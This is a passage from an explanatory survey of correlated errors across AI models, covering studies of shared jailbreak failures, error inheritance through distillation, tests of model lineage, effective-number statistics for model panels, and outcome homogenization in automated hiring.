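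*The Oracle's Fingerprint* measured shared errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models estimated the probabilities of 568 events, and their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper describes them as in effect "a single oracle with noise" and contrasts them with human forecasters, whose errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

The high correlation could arise without a shared mistake. A forecast's error is the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and all forecasters face the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters both know that each event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcomes contribute a variance of 0.25 to both sets of errors and the noise only 0.04, so the errors correlate at 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. The human figures come from earlier research, possibly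 with a different mix of questions, so the comparison with people is weak evidence too.

Shared sources are a more plausible explanation in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), which asked four models whether each of 300 writing systems had certain features. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of 3,000 items. If the models erred independently and equally often, each would have to be wrong 49 percent of the time to produce that many shared errors. Few people have written about rare scripts, so the models may well have learned from the same few texts. But the reference database could also be wrong in places, and comparing four finished models can't distinguish these explanations.

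There is little evidence on shared failures in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, beyond the small gap that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus found between programs from the same agent and programs from different agents. Tieman and Markou leave agents to future work, but point out that errors could build up when one model's output becomes another's input.

### Experiments on weights, data and teachers

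In all these studies, the researchers compared models that companies had already built. To isolate a cause, they would have to train models that differ in only one respect.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, did this for safety failures, meaning cases in which a model answers a request it should refuse. They started from 75 small base models, three for each of 25 collections of training data. The three models for each collection differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they saw the data. The researchers then gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, to make 150 models. For each pair, they calculated how closely the two models' failure rates matched across 3,212 prompts:

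| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates |
| --- | --- |
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same training data, but separate base models | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a base model raised the correlation by 0.173, while sharing training data raised it by only 0.032. The base model had the larger effect in all 25 data collections. Chang and colleagues also repeated one training run on different hardware, with the same starting weights and data order. The new models were barely more like the original than models from a separate run. Shared weaknesses therefore depended on having the same trained weights, since even an almost exact repetition of the training didn't reproduce them.

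Differences between data collections accounted for about half of the variation in models' overall failure rates but had little influence on which prompts caused the failures.

The result may not carry over to factual errors, since a model can't learn a fact that is missing from its data. Some of the 25 collections may also overlap, because collections can differ in how their makers filtered the text. The models had only about a billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models. Still, this is direct evidence that a shared base model causes shared failures. It also shows that the baseline can be high, since models that shared neither weights nor a data collection still correlated at 0.78. This is partly because some prompts make nearly every model fail.

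A second experiment isolated the teacher. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, trained teacher models to make a specific mistake, ending a list one item early, in about 20 percent of their answers. The student models almost never made this mistake at the start. The researchers then trained the students on the same task by several methods of distillation:

- Students that trained on answers written by the teacher picked up the mistake almost completely. Their error rate rose by 19 to 23 percentage points.
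- Other students wrote their own answers, and the training moved them towards the word the teacher would have chosen at each step. Their error rate rose by 13 to 23 points.
- A third set also wrote their own answers, but the teacher only graded the words they had chosen. Their error rate rose by less than 0.05 points in the standard training period of 42 steps.

The third method passes on few rare errors because a student that never ends a list early never gets a good grade for doing so. This protection can be temporary, since one student model acquired the mistake in three of eight runs when training lasted five times as long. Students that already made the mistake in about one answer in 900 reached at least half the teacher's rate within the standard training period.

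A teacher can therefore cause shared errors, but how many the two models share also depends on the distillation method and the student's existing tendencies. Li and colleagues planted simple mistakes in lists and database queries, so it is less clear how misconceptions about facts would spread. One student's inherited mistake didn't show up when they looked only at its most likely answer, so a comparison that takes a single top answer from each model could miss this kind of inheritance.

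The evidence for the other proposed causes is still correlational. These causes include web pages that several companies train on, similar human feedback, and convergence as models become more accurate. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the effects they found. Testing that would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which they consider an open problem.

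### What choosing a different company achieves

Comparing related and unrelated models gives a rough estimate of how much of the overlap comes from lineage. The last column of the table shows how much of the above-chance agreement in related pairs is missing from unrelated pairs. Chance means picking at random among the wrong options in the two leaderboards, and uncorrelated errors in the other studies.

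| Study | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Share due to the relationship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 0.54 | 0.40 | 34% |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | 0.62 | 0.60 | 7% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, three families | 0.36 | 0.30 | 19% |
| Chen, mixed tests | 0.53 | 0.46 | 13% |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.44 | 0.39 | 11% |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 5% |

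Known family ties thus account for roughly 5 to 35 percent of the overlap between related models. The highest figure comes from open models with the same company and architecture, many of which were adapted from a few base models. The share is much larger for near copies, such as the two Llama models that agreed on 97 percent of their shared errors, for which the same calculation gives 58 percent. Family ties would also account for a larger share if the baseline removed the effects of question difficulty and tempting answers.

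Choosing models from different companies therefore gives only a little independence. Suppose two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 10 questions in 1,000. With Chen's correlations on the mixed tests, both would be wrong on about 58 if they were from the same family and about 51 if they were from different families.

Kim and colleagues found something similar in their simulated job market. When every firm used the same model, many more applicants got no interview anywhere than when firms used different models. But it made little difference whether the different models came from one company or several.

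*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* also tested keeping only the best model from each of its seven families. By the paper's figures, the average correlation rose from 0.39 to about 0.44, probably because the most accurate models tend to fail on the same hard items.

Using a more accurate checker can reduce shared errors more than using an unrelated one. In the example with 1,000 questions, replacing the second model with one from a different family reduces the shared errors from 58 to 51. Replacing it with a model from the same family that is wrong only 5 percent of the time, at the same correlation, reduces them to about 40.

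## Counting coincident failures across a group of models

A report that a failure "appeared in 7 of 10 models" can overstate the number of separate confirmations if some of the models are related. Suppose six of the ten are siblings and the other four are unrelated to them and to one another, which makes five lineages. If the seven that failed are the six siblings and one other model, the failure has appeared in two lineages. If they are three siblings and all four of the others, it has appeared in all five.

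A reader can work out what such a figure is worth in four steps:

1. Decide what counts as one item.
2. Find out which items share a lineage.
3. Correct the count for shared lineage.
4. Report the number of systems and the number of lineages separately.

### What counts as one model

Different product names don't always mean different models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is available to all users. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. If both give the wrong date for a battle, a tally should count that as one failure.

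If the test is about helping with a cyberattack, however, it makes sense to record Fable and Mythos separately, since they differ in the part under test. Their results are still not independent, because a request that gets past Fable's safeguards reaches the same model.

Questions can be duplicates too. Ten rewordings of one question mostly test the same piece of knowledge, and ten attempts by one model at one question provide little evidence about other models. The right unit to count depends on the claim. Lineages are the right unit for a claim that models in general make a mistake, and products are the right unit for a claim that customers of most products will encounter it.

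### Tracing undisclosed lineage

Developers' documentation is the first place to look, but it is often missing or unverified, so researchers have developed statistical tests that compare either the models' weights or their outputs.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compare models' weights in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. Shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers, so there is no reason to expect similar units in the same positions in two models that started from separate random weights. A fine-tuned copy usually does have similar units in the same positions as the original, because training adjusts the units without moving them.

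The test matches each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the matched units sit in the same positions. For unrelated models the matching amounts to a random shuffle, which gives an exact p-value. Among 21 models with the same architecture, 69 of the 210 pairs were related, and the test found all of them. Their p-values were so small that a threshold strict enough to almost eliminate false alarms would still catch every related pair. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2.

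Someone could defeat this test by shuffling the units of a copied model. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version to withstand that, and it still detected a relationship after they retrained any one of the 32 main blocks of units from scratch. The second version doesn't give exact p-values, but on 141 unrelated pairs its results behaved much like exact p-values.

Both versions of the test need access to the weights, which rules out most commercial models. They also count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. The test is therefore poor evidence about whether models' errors are independent, though it is good evidence about whether they share weights.

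For a model that is available only through its answers, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for inherited mistakes. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars work out which copies descend from which by tracing variants that copyists passed on. The method has three stages:

1. Put 3,000 multiple-choice questions to the source model, with the options in several orders.
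2. Keep 40 questions on which the source consistently and confidently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives.
3. Put those 40 questions to the suspect and measure how often it gives the source's answers.

When the source was the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, a related model matched its preferred answer on 39 of the 40 selected questions, and an unrelated model matched it on 10. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the related model matched it on 32 and the unrelated model on 21. Selecting the questions removes most of the agreement that comes from models giving the right answer or a popular wrong one.

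Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of unrelated pairs would be wrongly flagged as related, the method detected 87.8 percent of the related pairs. They set this threshold using the same 770 pairs, so the method may work less well on new models. It also requires the source model's probabilities for each answer, which many commercial developers don't provide. A developer who knew which questions to expect could alter the suspect model's answers to them.

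Other output tests can be much weaker. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that methods based on similar outputs are not always reliable. On the same 770 pairs, the older test by Nikolić and colleagues detected only 19 percent of the related ones at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Much of the difference from *Stemma* arose because some models received prompts as plain text and others in a chat format. When every model received plain text, the older test ranked related pairs above unrelated ones slightly more reliably than *Stemma* did.

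Even if a test falsely links only 1 percent of unrelated pairs, a group of ten unrelated models has about a 36 percent chance of at least one false link, treating its 45 pairs as independent. One false link is enough to merge two lineages, much as the FBI's chaining method joined bullets that were quite unlike each other. Missed links do less harm in a large lineage, because two siblings are usually still connected through a third.

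Tracing lineage by shared mistakes can also be circular, as chaining was, so it should use different questions from the tally.

### How many independent models a group is worth

An analyst who knows the models' lineages can keep one model from each, give related models less weight, or estimate the correlations and adjust for them. The analyst can compare all three methods using the effective number, the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the correlated models. The formula comes from survey sampling, where people interviewed in the same neighbourhood often give similar answers.

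Suppose that n models each produce a result with variance σ², and that every pair of results has correlation ρ.

1. The variance of their sum is n variances plus n(n − 1) covariances, or nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ².
2. To get the average, divide the sum by n, which divides the variance by n². The result is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.
3. The average of m independent results has variance σ²/m.
4. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

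effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of models is n when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. As n grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.4, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent models.

Suppose the six siblings in the group of ten correlate at 0.8 with one another and all other correlations are zero. The variance of an equally weighted average is (10 + 6 × 5 × 0.8)/100 = 0.34, in units of σ², so the ten models are worth 1/0.34, or about 2.9, independent ones. The four unrelated models would be worth 4 by themselves, so adding the siblings at equal weight makes the average less informative.

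The best weighting avoids this by giving each sibling about 4 percent of the weight and each unrelated model about 19 percent. By the formula, the six siblings count as 6/(1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent models, so with this weighting they and the other four count as 5.2.

Studies have typically found correlations of around 0.4 even between the errors of models from different families. The last column of the table uses that figure for every pair except the siblings.

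| Method | Effective number, other pairs at 0 | Effective number, other pairs at 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten models count equally | 2.94 | 1.72 |
| One model per lineage | 5.00 | 1.92 |
| One vote per lineage, shared among its members | 5.17 | 1.95 |
| Best possible weights | 5.20 | 1.96 |

Splitting one vote among the members of each lineage is nearly as good as the best weighting in both columns and doesn't require an estimate of ρ. It also avoids choosing a representative for each lineage. That choice can matter, since keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* from 2.18 to 1.93.

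Calculating the best weights from estimated correlations is riskier, because small errors in the estimates can greatly change the weights. The same paper tried this on four data sets. On one, the calculated weights recovered about a fifth of the accuracy lost to correlation, but on another they did worse than a simple majority vote.

### The same problem in evolutionary biology

Biologists faced this difficulty when they compared species. In "Phylogenies and the Comparative Method" (1985), Joseph Felsenstein imagined 40 species that form two groups of 20 close relatives. Two traits, such as body size and brain size, could appear strongly related across all 40 species entirely because of one difference between the two groups' ancestors. In that case, the data contain only about two independent points.

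Felsenstein's solution was to compare relatives with each other. Differences between two sister species arose after their lines split, so they are independent of the differences within any other pair of sisters. The calculation works through the family tree from the tips to the root:

1. Take two species with the same immediate ancestor and subtract one trait value from the other.
2. Divide the difference by the square root of the total length of the two branches, since species have more time to diverge on longer branches.
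3. Replace the pair with an estimate of their ancestor's trait, giving more weight to the species on the shorter branch. Lengthen the ancestor's branch to allow for the uncertainty in this estimate.
4. Repeat until only the root remains.

A tree of n species gives n − 1 differences, called contrasts, which are independent if traits drift randomly and the branch lengths are right.

A similar comparison works for models. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) studied hiring decisions by ten open models, each from a different developer. Each model chose which of two invented applicants to call for interview. The study compared each base model with its post-trained version, which the developer had trained further to follow instructions and meet other goals. Because both versions share a base, the comparison largely removes any bias the base already had.

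Post-trained versions were 3.6 percent less likely to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten models shifted in this direction. If post-training shifted each model in a random direction, at least eight would move the same way about 11 percent of the time. The count alone is therefore only modest evidence of a general effect, though it ignores the size of each shift. Bone and colleagues' standard errors account for similarity among results within each hiring scenario but not for variation between models, so they may make the finding seem more likely to hold for an eleventh model than it is.

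Felsenstein's full method is harder to apply because it needs a tree in which each species has one parent. Merged models have two parents, and distillation can pass behaviour between distant branches. Branch length also has no good equivalent, since brief fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour more than long fine-tuning. For most tallies, treating each lineage as a single group is more practical.

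### Error bars from whole lineages

The bootstrap is a common way to put error bars on a failure rate such as 70 percent, or 7 failures in 10 models. An analyst draws ten models at random from the original ten, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst recalculates the failure rate, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results, which in this case is 40 to 100 percent.

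That calculation treats siblings as independent. To correct this, the analyst draws five times from the five lineages, again with replacement, and includes every member of each lineage drawn. If the failures are in the six siblings and one other model, the range becomes 0 to 95 percent. The lower limit drops to zero because about 8 percent of the resulting samples contain no failing lineage.

This method is unreliable with so few lineages. If all five fail, every draw gives a failure rate of 100 percent, and the error bar disappears. An exact calculation is better here. At 95 percent confidence, five failures in five independent lineages are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 55 percent. Ten failures in ten would raise that limit to 74 percent.

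What the analyst resamples also matters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* gives a range of 2.07 to 2.31 for its effective number, obtained by resampling the 1,000 test items. The range shows how the result might vary with other items of the same kind but, as the paper acknowledges, not with a different panel of judges.

### Votes, judges and safety tallies

In a majority vote among the ten models, the six siblings decide the result whenever they agree, whatever the other four answer. If each lineage had one vote, the siblings would together have one of the five votes.

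Even without such a bloc, correlation can make a vote much less accurate than expected. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had nine models vote on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their effective number was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The majority was right 72 percent of the time, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94 percent. The best single model scored 71.8 percent.

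All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If the models had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02 percent. Removing any one of six models made the majority vote more accurate, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro improved its accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. The first five models accounted for 90 percent of the panel's effective number.

Changing how the votes were combined hardly helped. Weighting the models by accuracy raised the score from 72.0 to 72.2 percent, and a statistical method that estimates each model's error rates without an answer key lowered it to 70.7 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help either, since it increased the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the effective number to 1.94.

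The same nine models then acted as judges, choosing the better of two responses to a prompt. The panel chose correctly 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for the best single judge and the 99.5 percent that a panel of independent judges would have reached. All nine favoured the response labelled A, despite being told to ignore the order. Adding more judges with the same bias would not cancel it out.

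Comparing the panel with the best single judge is slightly unfair, because identifying that judge requires the answer key that the panel is supposed to replace. A user without a key might still prefer the panel to a judge picked at random, but would pay for nine judges and get the equivalent of only about two independent opinions.

The main danger in tallying safety failures is counting many versions of one model as separate models. The jailbreak experiment by Chang and colleagues, which tested 150 models made in pairs from 75 base models, shows how large the correction can be. Failure rates correlated at 0.984 within pairs and 0.779 between unrelated models, though the second figure mostly reflects prompts that are hard for nearly every model.

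A tally for one particular prompt holds the prompt fixed, so it should use only the correlation that remains after removing that common part. For two models with the same base, this is roughly

(0.984 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779) = 0.93

The 150 models then count as about 78 independent ones (150/1.93). Accounting for the data shared within groups of six models reduces this to about 60. If 100 of the 150 models failed on a prompt, the estimated failure rate would still be 67 percent, but its error bars should be those of a sample of 60 independent models.

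### When the correlation varies by question

A single ρ can be too crude for calculating the effective number, because the correlation between models' failures varies with the kind of question. In the sentence task, the nine models were worth 1.85 independent ones on items where the second sentence contradicted the first, and 2.40 on items where it neither contradicted the first nor followed from it. On items where at least 80 percent of the human annotators agreed, they were worth 2.67. A user who mostly needs to detect contradictions should rely on the 1.85 figure.

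Despite this variation, the effective number of models stayed below three, out of nine, on every kind of item. Across the other data sets and prompt wordings, it stayed between 1.9 and 2.5. Differences in correlation between pairs of models also had little effect, since a second method that allows for them gave 2.16, compared with 2.18 from the formula.

The objection is much stronger when we measure how often every model fails at once, because two groups can have the same error rate and ρ but very different rates of total failure. Suppose ten models each get 10 percent of questions wrong and every pair correlates at 0.3, so the effective number is 2.7.

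- In one group, all ten models give a single shared result on 30 percent of questions and answer independently on the rest. All ten are wrong on about 3 percent of questions.
- In the other group, 27 percent of questions are difficult. Each model has an independent 37 percent chance of missing a difficult question and never misses an easy one. All ten are wrong on about 1 question in 77,000.

The effective number describes how precise an average is. Correlations between pairs contain too little information to predict what ten models will do together. Chen found the same problem in real data, where pairwise correlations predicted a rate of total failure less than half the actual rate. An analyst who cares about total failure should count it directly and estimate ρ separately for each important category of question.

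### Counting systems for exposure and lineages for replication

For the first case at the start of this section, a full report would read "7 of 10 models, in 2 of 5 lineages". The 7 of 10 measures exposure, meaning how many of the available systems can fail their users in this way. It would be more useful if weighted by how many people use each system. The 2 of 5 measures replication, meaning how often the failure has arisen separately. A developer looking for the cause would learn from it that the failure is not limited to one base model.

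Automated hiring shows why both counts matter. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data on about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, obtained from pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened applicants by their performance in online games. Forty-two of the pymetrics models each served more than one employer. If two employers use the same model and it rejects an applicant, the applicant loses two opportunities, but the second rejection is no further evidence that the applicant is unsuitable.

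Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten. If the rejections were independent and occurred at the average rate of 41.8 percent, only about 0.02 percent of these applicants would be rejected from all ten, though this comparison is rough because some positions were much more selective than others. Shared models are only part of the explanation. The company also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so different models often judged an applicant on the same performance.

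Bommasani and his co-authors contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The difference suggests that the algorithms had an effect, but the experimenters presumably designed their applications to be similar in quality. Real applicants vary more, and weak ones would often be rejected everywhere even if employers judged them independently.

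### People whom every system fails

The usual name for this pattern is outcome homogenization. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, defined a measure of it for individuals:

homogenization = share of people failed by every system / product of the systems' failure rates

A value of 1 means that all the systems fail the same person as often as they would if their failures were independent. To test whether shared components raise this value, Bommasani and colleagues trained small models to predict outcomes such as credit risk and employment. The value was generally higher for models trained on the same examples than for models trained on separate samples of the same data. Average error rates were nearly identical in the two cases, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

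A shared base model can increase or reduce homogenization, depending on the alternative and on how developers adapt the base. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch had more homogeneous failures than models adapted from one large image model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that the large model's broad training kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the small set of photographs. On text, failures were most homogeneous when the researchers left the shared model's weights unchanged and trained only a final layer for each task.

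*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compares three commercial services on each of eleven data sets, with services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On every data set, all three services failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The table shows four of the data sets, and its last three columns are calculated from the published error rates.

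| Task | Best service's error rate | Failed by all three | Expected if independent | Ratio | Share of the best service's errors that all three made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.004% | 260 | 53% |
| Sentiment (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 6.5% | 0.30% | 22 | 59% |
| Facial emotion (RAFDB) | 28.3% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 4 | 54% |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 13.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 | 32% |

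The ratio is 260 for spoken commands and 4 for facial emotion, yet in both tasks the other two services also failed on about half of the inputs that the best service got wrong. The ratio is so large for spoken commands mainly because errors were rare, which makes the expected overlap tiny. This makes the ratio a poor way to compare tasks of different difficulty. The last column is easier to interpret because it shows how often trying the other two services would not help someone whom the best service fails.

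Toups and his co-authors chose not to adjust for some items being harder than others. They argue that difficulty depends on who is judging, and report that they easily labelled examples that all three services got wrong. This is reasonable for measuring exposure, but not for deciding whether the services had a common origin.

Improving one service raised its average score but did little for the people whom all three failed. When Amazon's service improved on the WAIMAI reviews between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 303 of its errors, and for each of those reviews at least one other service had already been right. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues examined, items that both other services had missed made up 27 percent of the errors available to correct but only 10 percent of the corrections.

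Later work on language models suggests that post-training can increase exclusion. In the hiring experiment by Bone and colleagues, the share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6 percent with the base models to 17.3 percent with the post-trained ones. Much of the increase probably came from the models getting better at recognising relevant skills and qualifications, which employers would want. But the exclusion rate also ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across demographic groups, mainly because of bias against older applicants.

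Some philosophers and economists doubt that being rejected by every hiring system is a serious harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) looks at who eventually gets a job instead of who passes each screening, and suggests that even the greatest possible correlation between firms' decisions may be fairly benign. Peng and Garg, as summarised by Kim and colleagues, point out that about the same number of people get hired whether or not firms' decisions are correlated. Applicants whom every firm wants also gain more choice of employer.

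If the number of jobs is fixed, rejecting one applicant everywhere leaves a place for someone else. The philosopher Kathleen Creel accepts that moving exclusion from one group to another would achieve little. Her objection applies where a feasible and cheap alternative would reduce total exclusion, for example by guaranteeing more people a chance of being considered by a human. The argument about a fixed number of jobs also doesn't apply to speech recognition or medical diagnosis, where one person's correct result doesn't prevent another person from getting one.
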